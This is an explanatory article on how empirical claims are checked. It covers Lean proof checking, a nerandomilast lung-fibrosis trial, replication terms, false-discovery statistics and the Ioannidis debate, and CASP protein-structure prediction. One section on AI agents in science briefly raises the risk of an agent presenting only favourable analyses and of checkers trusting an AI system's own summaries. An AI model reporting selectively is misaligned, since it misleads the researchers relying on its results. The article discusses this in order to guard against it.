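# Experiments and replication as checks on empirical scientific claims

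## What it means to check an empirical claim

An empirical claim is a statement about the world that observation or experiment could count for or against, such as "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" or "This drug slows lung scarring." Scientists check such claims by running experiments, repeating each other's studies, publishing forecasts and waiting for the outcomes, and testing drugs in clinical trials. These checks are slower, more expensive and noisier than checking a mathematical proof. The difference matters more than it used to because AI systems now produce hypotheses, experimental designs and data analyses in large numbers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a widening gap between the supply of such ideas and the means of testing them.

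### A proof and a drug

A mathematician who wants a computer to check a theorem can write it in a proof assistant such as Lean, which is also a programming language. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes three parts: a statement in a fixed formal syntax, a script that assembles a full logical derivation, and a small program, the kernel, that verifies the result. Lean's designers keep the kernel small so that other people can audit it. The kernel either accepts or rejects the derivation, and it is fast. In the timings in *Lean4Lean* (2024), a laptop processor rechecked Lean's whole core library in 37 seconds. Mathlib, the largest library of formal mathematics, took about 45 minutes together with the libraries it depends on, and a single theorem is a tiny part of that.

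Even a formal proof leaves some doubt. A bug in the kernel could let through a proof of a false statement, from which every other statement follows, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends independently written kernels to guard against this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem states. The kernel checks only the proof, so someone can validly prove a formal statement that is not quite the one they had in mind. Still, the manual can list the remaining assumptions in five lines, while nobody could list the assumptions behind a claim about a drug so briefly.

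Richeldi, Azuma and colleagues (2025), in *Nerandomilast in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, tested a pill against a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs without a known cause. They randomly assigned 1,177 patients to a higher dose, a lower dose or a placebo (a dummy pill) and measured each patient's forced vital capacity, the most air a person can force out after a deep breath (Pulmonary Fibrosis News, *Nerandomilast slows lung function decline in IPF, PPF*). After 52 weeks, the placebo group had lost an average of 183.5 ml and the higher-dose group 114.7 ml. The difference is 68.8 ml, with a 95% confidence interval from 30.3 to 107.4 ml. If investigators ran the same trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. These data would fit a benefit half as large as 68.8 ml or one and a half times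 as large.

The answer took a long time. According to the medical news outlet AJMC (2025), the trial drew patients from 36 countries, the sponsor announced first results in September 2024, and full results followed in May 2025. The main result needed a year of data on the patients, so the last of them must have started by about September 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in October 2025, as Respiratory Therapy reports. Approval therefore came about two years after the last enrolment, not counting the time spent on recruitment, the earlier 12-week trial, or the laboratory work.

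### From hypothesis to conclusion

The drug blocks an enzyme, phosphodiesterase 4B, and the hypothesis is that this reduces inflammation and scarring, so that the lungs lose capacity more slowly. That hypothesis could be false. A looser version, such as "the drug is good for the lungs," would be too vague to test because almost any result would fit it. Trial investigators guard against vagueness by naming a primary endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the trial, before they see the data. In this trial, it was the change in forced vital capacity at week 52.

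The check also depends on the trial's design. Patients on the higher dose of nerandomilast got worse over the year, so without a placebo group the drug would have looked useless. Other design faults are harder to foresee. About a third of the patients were also taking pirfenidone, an older drug for the same disease. Oldham, Azuma and colleagues (2026) report in *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that pirfenidone cut the level of nerandomilast in the blood by about half, and the lower dose did not work in those patients. A trial that enrolled only pirfenidone users and tested only the lower dose could have led researchers to abandon the drug.

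Measurements can also be unreliable. Scarring reduces forced vital capacity, which is a volume of air, but so does a breath taken without full effort. The doctors running the trial reported some of its other outcomes, such as hospital admissions for breathing trouble, and no independent panel confirmed them.

Analysts have to decide how to handle patients who die during the study, since a patient who dies in month eight has no reading at week 52. For the main result, the statisticians replaced such missing readings with a poor value, based on the tenth percentile of all patients' readings at that visit. For the later analysis of the full follow-up, Oldham and colleagues filled in nothing, which amounts to assuming that the missing readings would have followed the trend of the patient's own group. Both choices are defensible, and they can give different results.

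The last step is to draw a conclusion, and the usual mistake is to claim more than the measurement supports. Richeldi and colleagues concluded that patients on the drug had a smaller decline in forced vital capacity over 52 weeks. That is a narrower claim than "slows scarring" and much narrower than "keeps patients alive and out of hospital". In the same patients, Oldham and colleagues found no effect on an outcome that might sound equivalent: the time until a patient had a sudden worsening, was admitted to hospital for breathing trouble, or died. The hazard ratio for the higher dose was 0.99 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.31), where 1 means that such events came at the same rate as on placebo.

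### When an AI system does the steps

AI systems now produce the hypothesis, the design and the analysis, and a check that suits one of these can be worthless for another.

Reading can show whether a hypothesis is new and whether known results already contradict it, but not whether it is true. Google DeepMind gives the example of an AI agent (a language model with a goal and tools to pursue it) that proposes a genetic lead for reversing the ageing of cells. Someone still has to grow the cells to test it. Before the experiment, someone also needs to review the design to check that the groups are comparable and large enough and that the measurement bears on the hypothesis. Running the experiment will not reveal a flaw in the design, because a badly designed experiment still produces numbers.

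An analysis can be bad science even if another person can rerun its code. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which concerns a platform for brain-imaging data, separates two layers of checking. The first confirms that the commands finished and that the required files and statistics exist. An analysis can pass this layer and still fail the second, scientific one, for instance because of leakage (information about the answer has slipped into the data used to predict it) or because its conclusion is inflated. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) adds that a checker should work from the raw logs and data, not the AI system's own summary.

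In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) assessed an AI system of the same name that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. They sorted 102 statements from three reports into data analysis, literature and interpretation. To check them, scientists redid analyses or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the system's code or citations. Interpretations are harder to check this way. In one run, Kosmos inferred from the levels of chemicals in mouse brains that the brain was recycling certain molecules rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues concede that levels at one moment cannot establish how fast a chemical pathway is running, so another scientist could reproduce every number without settling whether the conclusion was right.

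Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, worry that an agent can keep producing plausible analyses of one dataset while a reader sees only those that came out well. They want researchers to use agents to look for ways a claim can fail. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a discovery deserves trust when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgement, determines what counts. Lean can be that verifier in mathematics, but for an empirical claim people have to assemble one from several partial checks.

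### Repeating a study

People often confuse the names of three of those checks. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) gives each a distinct definition, and the lung trial can illustrate all three.

A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data. A second statistician applies the same method to the readings of the same 1,177 patients and checks whether the result is still 68.8 ml. A robustness check applies a different but defensible analysis to the same data, for example by handling the deaths differently. A replication tests the claim with new or independent data, which here would mean a second trial with other patients.

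A study can pass one of these checks and fail another. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that researchers in a large programme on the social and behavioural sciences found the measures only weakly related. A claim can also pass all three and still be false. If every trial used the same faulty breathing meter, the results could agree perfectly and be wrong.

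### Effects, errors and fair comparisons

An effect size measures how large a difference or relationship is. Researchers often give it in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. If tutoring raises test scores by 5 points and the standard deviation of scores is 10, the effect size is 0.5. On a test with a standard deviation of 50, the same 5 points would be an effect size of 0.1, which would be hard to notice.

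The false positive rate is the chance that a test reports an effect when there is none. Suppose someone suspects a coin of bias, tosses it 20 times, and decides to call it biased if either side comes up 15 times or more. A fair coin will do that about 4% of the time. By convention many fields accept a rate of 5%. (How much a positive result is then worth depends also on how many of the tested ideas were true to begin with.)

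Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, the 20-toss test detects this bias only about 13% of the time. With 200 tosses and a threshold of 115 heads or 115 tails, the false positive rate is still about 4%, but the power rises to nearly 80%. So when a small study finds no effect, that is often only weak evidence that there is none.

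Confounding is a distortion that arises when something else influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example. Children who play more violent video games may also be more aggressive in the playground, but parental neglect could cause both. Aggression might also lead children to play violent games, rather than the reverse. Observing more children in the same way will not show which explanation is correct.

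Randomisation, such as tossing a coin to decide which children play the games, puts roughly equal numbers of neglected children in both groups. It does the same for children with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to record. In a small study, though, chance can still leave the groups unbalanced.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received what. An adult who scores playground aggression and knows which children played the games may score jostling as shoving. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who received the drug. Blinding can fail when side effects reveal the treatment. In the nerandomilast trial, 41.3% of the higher-dose group reported diarrhoea, against 16.0% on placebo, so some patients may have guessed which they were taking.

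### What a failed prediction leaves open

Suppose researchers think that an enzyme drives scarring. They predict that a compound that blocks the enzyme will reduce the amount of collagen, the main protein of scar tissue, that lung cells make in a dish. They add the compound, measure the collagen and find no change. They would get this result if the enzyme had nothing to do with scarring, but also if the compound had broken down in the freezer and never blocked the enzyme.

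Write H for the hypothesis and A₁ to Aₙ for the other assumptions behind the prediction, such as that the compound was intact, that the cells were healthy, and that the collagen assay works. The prediction follows from H and all the A's together. If it fails, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century, writing that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, so it is now called the Duhem-Quine problem.

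Astronomers have guessed both right and wrong about whether a failed prediction came from an error in the theory or in another assumption. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

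So as a matter of logic, a stubborn scientist can save any hypothesis. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that ordinary principles of good reasoning rule out most of these escapes, even though they are logically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that for Quine those principles are themselves open to revision, so Laudan has not quite answered him. Laudan's point is more useful in the laboratory. The researchers can thaw a fresh batch, measure directly whether the enzyme is blocked, and test whether the assay detects the effect of a second compound already known to reduce collagen. If the enzyme is blocked and the assay works, but the fresh batch still does not reduce collagen, there is strong reason to doubt the hypothesis. Each control takes time, however, and rests on assumptions of its own.

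A successful prediction does not prove a hypothesis, even when the same experiment rules out a rival. Duhem noted that two rival hypotheses in physics can both be false, because the right one may be something nobody has thought of yet. He contrasted this with geometry, where if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true.

### Four questions for any check

We can judge a check by how long it takes, how much it costs, how often it passes a false claim or misses a true one, and whether it measures what was claimed. For a Lean proof, the first three are satisfactory, and the fourth depends on whether the formal statement is the intended one.

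Improving a test of an empirical claim in one respect usually makes it worse in another. The sponsor of the lung trial could have saved money by enrolling fewer patients, but the trial would have lost power. Stopping at 12 weeks would have revealed little about a disease that lasts for years. Death would have been a primary endpoint closer to what patients care about than millilitres of air, but only about one patient in eleven died during the whole follow-up, so the trial would have needed far more patients or far more time. This is why researchers are drawn to surrogate measures, which are quick or cheap measurements used in place of the outcome that matters. There is persistent doubt, however, about whether a surrogate and that outcome change together.

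## How much a single noisy result can show

When a test has a false positive rate of 5%, much more than one in twenty of its positive results can be wrong. The 5% is the share of false hypotheses that test positive, so if researchers test a great many false hypotheses, 5% of them can outnumber all the true ones.

### A thousand foods

Suppose researchers want to know which of 1,000 foods lower blood pressure, and only 10 do. For each food, they compare people who eat it with people who don't. Their test has 80% power, so it detects 8 of the 10 foods that work. With a false positive rate of 5%, about 50 of the 990 foods that don't work also test positive. Of the roughly 58 positive results, 8 are true, so the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are true) is about 14%.

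Write π for the base rate (the share of tested hypotheses that are true) and α for the false positive rate. Then

positive predictive value = (power × π) / (power × π + α × (1 − π)).

This calculation is easier to repeat with odds. Before the test, the odds that a given food works are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by the power divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds become 16 to 99, or about 14%, as before. If the food then passes a second, independent test on new people, the odds are multiplied by 16 again and become 256 to 99, or about 72%. Out of 1,000 such foods, an average of 6.4 that work and 2.5 that don't would pass both tests.

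In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the epidemiologist Ioannidis (2005) applied this reasoning to medical research. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* compares it to the way doctors interpret a diagnostic test, where a positive result for a rare disease is often a false alarm. Without any bias, a positive finding is more likely true than false only if the power times the prior odds exceeds α. At 80% power and α = 0.05, that requires more than one in 17 tested hypotheses to be true.

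Ioannidis then put in values for different kinds of study, with an allowance for bias. A positive result from a good randomised trial, of a treatment that had a 50% chance of working, would be true about 85% of the time. The figure fell to about one in four for small early-phase trials, and to one in five for well-powered exploratory studies of disease in populations, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. He concluded that most findings are false for most study designs and most fields. These figures are only as reliable as the base rates and amounts of bias behind them, which he assumed rather than measured.

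### Errors that come back every time

The rise from 14% to 72% depends on the second test's errors being independent of the first's. This assumption is reasonable for bad luck in sampling, but not for confounding. If richer people eat more of certain foods and also have lower blood pressure for reasons unrelated to food, a survey of new people would show the same pattern.

Suppose confounding makes 20% of the useless foods, 198 of them, pass every test. After two surveys, an average of 6.4 true foods remain along with 200 false ones, so the positive predictive value is about 3%. More surveys lower it slightly, because true foods keep dropping out by chance while the confounded ones never do. After ten surveys, about one true food is left, with 198 false ones.

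Making each survey enormous wouldn't help much either. Even if the surveys detected every true food and produced no false positives by chance, only 10 of the 208 survivors would be true, or about 5%. Ioannidis (2007), replying to critics, gives R/(R + u) as the upper limit on the positive predictive value, however accurate the test is otherwise. Here R is the odds before the study, and u is the share of would-be negative results that bias turns into positive ones. To get above 50%, researchers have to bring u below R.

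Repetition removes random error but not shared bias, so it helps to use a test without that bias. If the researchers run a randomised trial of each food that passed two surveys, with the same power and false positive rate, the share of positive results that are true rises from 3% to about 34%. A second round of trials raises it to 89%.

In an extreme case, every hypothesis in a field is false. Ioannidis imagines a literature that links each of 60 nutrients to a 20% to 40% difference in the risk of some tumour, when none of them affects that risk. The reported effects would then measure the field's bias, and the most impressive ones would come from the worst studies.

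### The dispute over Ioannidis's argument

In a letter to the journal, Goodman and Greenland (2007) called Ioannidis's argument partly circular. In his calculation, the only kinds of study whose findings ended up with more than a 50% chance of being true were those he had given at least a 50% chance at the start. They attributed this to two features of his model and set out the details in a longer paper, *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (2007).

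The model applies the same factor of 16 to every significant result, but that factor is an average. A P-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is 0.05 or less. A food with a P-value of exactly 0.05 goes from 1% to only 2.6%, according to Goodman and Greenland, while one with a P-value of 0.001 goes to 50%. A reader who knows the actual P-values can therefore make much better estimates than by assigning 14% to every food on the list.

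They also objected to the bias term. A bias of 10%, which Ioannidis assigned to large and well-designed trials, cuts the factor from 16 to 5.7, and a bias of 30% cuts it to below 3. In an exploratory study, a hypothesis that starts with a 9% chance of being true would reach 62% without the bias term, but only 20% with it. The term also gives equal weight to practices that do different amounts of harm. Suppose a heart drug has no clear effect on deaths but a strong one on heart function. Investigators who emphasise the heart function mislead readers less than investigators who falsify the figures on deaths.

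Ioannidis answered that his equations work for any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had P-values between 0.01 and 0.05. That is a good reply for those studies, since such P-values are too weak to make an unlikely hypothesis probable. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* puts the error rate at 30% or more for anyone who claims a discovery at P = 0.05, even without bias. But Goodman and Greenland are right that a calculation from assumed inputs doesn't prove anything about the actual literature. They agreed that false findings are more common than many readers suspect, but called the claim that most findings are false unproven.

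The two sides also argued about "hot" fields, where Ioannidis said findings are less trustworthy because many teams are chasing them. If ten teams each test all 1,000 foods (with no confounding) and a reader hears only that at least one team succeeded, about 400 useless foods qualify, and only 2.5% of the qualifying foods are real. Goodman and Greenland replied that any one team's positive result, taken alone, is as strong as evidence as it always was. Both statements are correct, and the difference depends on whether the reader also hears about the failures. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated what happens when readers can count the successes. By their formula, a food that passes at least four of the ten tests has about a 91% chance of being real, though they note that they left bias out.

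In *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, Jager and Leek (2013) tried to measure the error rate instead of assuming it. They wrote a program that collected 5,322 P-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical journals. If a hypothesis is false, every P-value is equally likely, so those below 0.05 should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas they should be concentrated near 0 if it is true. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of these two patterns to the data and estimated that 14% of the reported discoveries were false.

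The method relies on researchers calculating and reporting their P-values honestly. When Jager and Leek simulated researchers who ran 20 tests and reported only the best, the method's estimate came out too low. The journals they studied are also unusual. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* estimated higher error rates in cancer journals than in general medical journals, and in less-cited journals than in more-cited ones.

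Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, responded to several of the criticisms. They kept only clinical trials, used one P-value per abstract, and estimated the largest share of false positives that would fit the data. They got 13%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. They also estimated that about 30% of all tests run, published or not, were significant. The figure is 6% in the food example, so trials in leading journals evidently start from much better hypotheses.

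The 14% estimate contradicts Ioannidis less than it may seem to, because he had himself put the error rate for good trials at about 15%. The main disagreement is about other kinds of research. Leek (2013), in *Is most science false?*, thought it "pretty unlikely" that most published research is false, but added that the answer depends on the field and on what "false" means. *Different methods* (2021), a comment in a Norwegian medical journal, calls 14% far too low and cites six famous observational studies, five of which it counts as false positives. Six studies is a very small sample, and the five include effects that were real but greatly exaggerated.

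Jager and Leek did find a low rate of false discoveries, 11%, in an epidemiology journal that publishes many observational studies. But their method can't detect confounding. A confounded food really is associated with low blood pressure, so in a large survey its P-values cluster near zero, as they would if the food lowered blood pressure. In the first survey of the confounded foods, the method would count the 198 as true and estimate that about 16% of the discoveries were false, when the real figure is 97%. This is a minor problem for randomised trials, but in observational research it means that a low estimate is weak evidence that the causal claims are right.

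### What 80% power costs

The example has so far taken 80% power for granted, and researchers have to pay for it in participants. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error. As Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note, a study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If there are n people in each of two groups, and we measure the effect d in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

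n ≈ 16/d² people per group.

Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes 64 people per group, an effect of 0.2 takes 400, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In the nerandomilast trial, the confidence interval implies that patients' changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of roughly 275 ml, so a benefit of 68.8 ml is an effect of about 0.25. Detecting an effect of that size takes 256 patients per group, and the trial had around 390.

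If each participant costs $100 (an invented figure) and a food that works has an effect of 0.2, each comparison takes 800 people and costs $80,000, so testing all 1,000 foods costs $80 million. Retesting the 58 that passed costs less than $5 million more and raises the share of passing foods that work from 14% to 72%. On average, though, 1.6 of the 8 working foods that passed the first test fail the retest. Using a stricter threshold of 0.01 from the start, while keeping 80% power, would have required about 50% more people and cost roughly $40 million more, and the share would have been only 45%. When most hypotheses are false, it is much cheaper to test everything once and retest what passes than to use a stricter threshold.

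Skipping hopeless candidates costs even less. If an expert could strike 900 useless foods from the list without losing a good one, the first round would cost $8 million and 64% of the positives would be true. Ioannidis similarly advises saving large studies for hypotheses that already have a considerable chance of being true. However, it is hard to find an expert, or a cheap preliminary test, that can rule out so many candidates so accurately.

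### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A hypothesis can be true while the published effect is several times too big. Suppose a food has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but the researchers, hoping for 0.5, recruit 64 people per group. Their standard error is 0.18, and a result is significant only if it is about two standard errors from zero, or at least 0.35, so no significant result can be accurate. Their power is about 20%, and the significant results they do get show an average effect of about 0.45, more than twice the true one.

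An inflated estimate can also make the next study too small. Someone who believes the 0.45 and applies the sample-size rule will recruit about 80 people per group to replicate it. With a true effect of 0.2, that replication has about a 25% chance of detecting the effect, so it will probably fail even though the food works.

Gelman and Carlin use the term "exaggeration ratio" for the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. In one of their examples, a study reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Voters' preferences move little during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption,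 the study had 6% power, significant results would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction.

Even a study with a large sample can mislead if the true effect is small enough. Another study, of 2,972 people, reported that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. Known influences on the sex ratio are mostly around 1 point or less. If the true gap were 1 point, a statistically significant result would overstate it about eightfold and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.1 points, a good comparison would need at least a million parents.

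These calculations need a guess at the true effect from outside the study, and the published literature is a poor source because its estimates have been through the same filter. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, adds that Gelman now says he would not use the method in practice, and sees its value as mainly rhetorical. That is a fair criticism of any precise figure such as 9.7, but where only large estimates can pass the filter, the ones that pass will still be too large on average. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis (“power calculations”)* (2017), a blog post by Gelman, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay.

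### Picking the best of many candidates

The same thing happens without a significance test when someone ranks many candidates and picks the top one. If a laboratory screens compounds by how much they reduce scar protein in dishes of cells, the compound with the best score is probably better than average, but chance probably also raised its score.

Suppose the compounds' true effects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and each measurement adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Then the best guess at a compound's true effect, given its measured one, is

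expected true effect = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (measured effect − m).

Suppose the true effects of a group of compounds have mean m and standard deviation τ, and each score is a compound's true effect plus noise with standard deviation σ. The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between compounds. Statisticians estimate a compound's true effect by multiplying its score's distance from m by this fraction and adding the result to m, a correction called shrinkage. For example, suppose m is 0, τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, where σ is about the noise from comparing 12 or 13 treated dishes with as many untreated ones. The fraction is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, so a compound that scores 1.0 probably has a true effect of about 0.2.

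| Compounds screened | Average score of the winner | Winner's average true effect | True effect of the best compound on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

The winner's true effect increases slowly as the list of compounds gets longer. Going from 10 compounds to 10,000 adds 0.20 to the winner's true effect and 1.03 to its score, so most of the apparent improvement is luck. The gap between the winner's true effect and that of the best compound on the list also widens.

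The table assumes that the added compounds are as good on average as the first ones. If they are mostly useless, a longer list can be worse than a short one. In the foods example without the confounding, if the list grows to 100,000 while the number that work stays at 10, then 8 foods that work pass along with 5,000 that don't, and only 0.16% of the positives are true. Ioannidis gets a similar 0.12% for a search through 100,000 genetic variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia.

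Looking only at the top of the list also stops working as the list grows. A food that works scores 2.8 standard errors on average, and the best of the ten scores about 4.3. The luckiest of 990 useless foods scores about 3.2, but the luckiest of 100,000 scores about 4.4. *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science* (Arias-Castro, 2016) shows that this is a general limit. Once the hypotheses far outnumber the discoveries to be made, nobody can reliably pick out the true ones, even if every test is free of bias. Using an AI system to lengthen the list can therefore make the true hypotheses harder to identify.

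Measuring each candidate more helps, and a laboratory can often do this by testing fewer candidates. Screening 1,000 compounds with 12 or 13 treated dishes each uses about 12,500 treated dishes and yields a winner with an average true effect of 0.29. If the laboratory picks 100 of the compounds at random and gives each 125 treated dishes, the winner's average true effect rises to 0.42. With ten compounds and 1,250 dishes each, it falls to 0.30, because the measurements are excellent but there are few compounds to choose from.

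## Blind prediction of protein structures

Protein structure prediction avoids most of these problems. Researchers compare the structure a program predicts with the measured one, position by position, and the test's organisers count every team's failures as well as its successes.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape is essential to what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule and lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

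Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene, but measuring the protein's shape is slow and expensive. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, a laboratory has to purify the protein, find conditions in which it crystallizes (for some methods), and then work out where the atoms are, for instance from how the crystals scatter X-rays. The protein structure problem is to compute the shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

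### How CASP works

Researchers used to test their prediction programs on structures that were already published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias the predictions towards the known results, even when people are careful. For example, a programmer who tries ten settings and keeps the one that best fits the published structure has unintentionally used that structure to make the prediction.

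In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since. Laboratories that have measured a protein's structure, or are about to, give CASP the protein's sequence and keep the structure secret. In its call for targets, CASP rules out revealing the structure in papers, preprints, database releases or conference materials until the predictions are in. CASP posts the sequence for teams to work from. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, teams of people usually get two weeks and automatic servers 72 hours, and each team may submit up to five models of the structure.

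Independent assessors compare the models with the measurements. Under the rules of the latest round (CASP, 2026), assessors can't compete in the part they judge, and participants can't contact them directly. The 2024 round, CASP16, involved 110 research groups, 101 targets from 56 laboratories, and over 128,000 submissions, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

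### Scoring a model

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the measured structure and finds how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its measured position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the score as

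GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Suppose a protein has ten residues, and a model puts them 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 12 Å from where they should be. Four are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å. The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90)/4, or 67.5.

If the worst residue were 50 Å out instead of 12, the score would still be 67.5. This is useful because the end of a chain is often loose, and one misplaced end shouldn't greatly lower the score of an otherwise good model. The root mean square distance, another common measure, would rise from 4.5 to 16 Å.

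GDT_TS can heavily penalize an error at a hinge. If a model has both halves of a protein right but joins them at the wrong angle, only one half can lie on top of the measured structure, and the score can fall to about 50. The assessors therefore often score domains, the compact parts of a protein, separately. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, kept two domains together only if most groups could predict their relative orientation. That rule could hide a common failure, because it excludes the errors that most groups made. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 42 of the 54 units in their comparison were complete proteins, and that in nearly all the divided proteins the hinge was probably flexible, so there may have been no single correct angle.

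### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

In the early rounds, the assessors mostly tried to find out whether the methods were any use. In 2018 Google DeepMind entered a program called AlphaFold, and for the first time the competitors got the overall fold of most proteins right. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, brought the median score for the best model of each protein above 90, and many of the models were about as accurate as the experiments.

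AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so residues that change together over evolution are probably neighbours. DeepMind trained the program on structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

At CASP, DeepMind and its rivals all predicted the structures of the same proteins without having the answers. If DeepMind had announced the same accuracy on published structures, sceptics could reasonably have suspected that the program had been trained on them. Many academics had mixed feelings about the 2018 result. Understanding AI quotes one of them, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worried about whether their field had a future but did not question the result. Two of AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize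 in Chemistry with an outside academic.

### What the programs can and can't predict

By 2024, the structures of single proteins had become almost too easy to predict. Yuan and colleagues found no target whose fold the competitors had missed entirely. Scores were hardly better than in 2022, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out in between. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty in the measured structures, which most models already matched as closely as that uncertainty allows.

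Some predictions still failed. In one case, the laboratory had measured a fragment of a bird virus protein that ended partway through a domain, at a point where the virus doesn't cut the protein. The cut seems to have changed the fold, so that a piece which probably forms a helix in the full protein bent back and joined a sheet. Most models showed the helix anyway. AlphaFold is known to be insensitive to cuts and mutations, which matters to anyone using it to predict what a mutation does. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also advises caution with novel proteins, since the successes were mostly for proteins with at least a distant relative among the known structures.

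Predictions were worse for complexes, in which two or more proteins bind to each other. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* that more than 30% of these targets were very hard, and that each group got only about a quarter of the hard ones right. Many of them were antibodies attached to the molecules they bind. The two haven't evolved together, so there are no matching mutations for a program to use.

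One group, kozakovvajda, got over 60% of the antibody complexes right. It started from physics-based docking, in which a computer tries many ways of fitting two shapes together. This is promising, but there were only eight such targets, and the group scored poorly on three of them. If fifty groups each had an independent one-in-four chance of getting each target right, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one group got five or more of the eight. Real groups aren't independent, since most of them use AlphaFold, so luck is a weaker explanation than this calculation suggests. More targets would settle whether the result was luck, and CASP made immune complexes a separate category in 2026.

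For RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds, almost all models were poor unless a related structure was available to copy. The AI methods did no better than older ones. CASP notes that people had claimed deep learning had solved this problem, but the blind test showed that it hadn't. A likely reason is the shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

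Drug companies care most about ligands, the small molecules that bind to a protein, and they supplied CASP16 with unpublished structures of four proteins with ligands attached. AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand with a median error of just over 1 Å, far better than a traditional program. Researchers usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want 1 Å, which about half the models achieved. The four proteins were also well studied, and accuracy is known to drop sharply on new ones.

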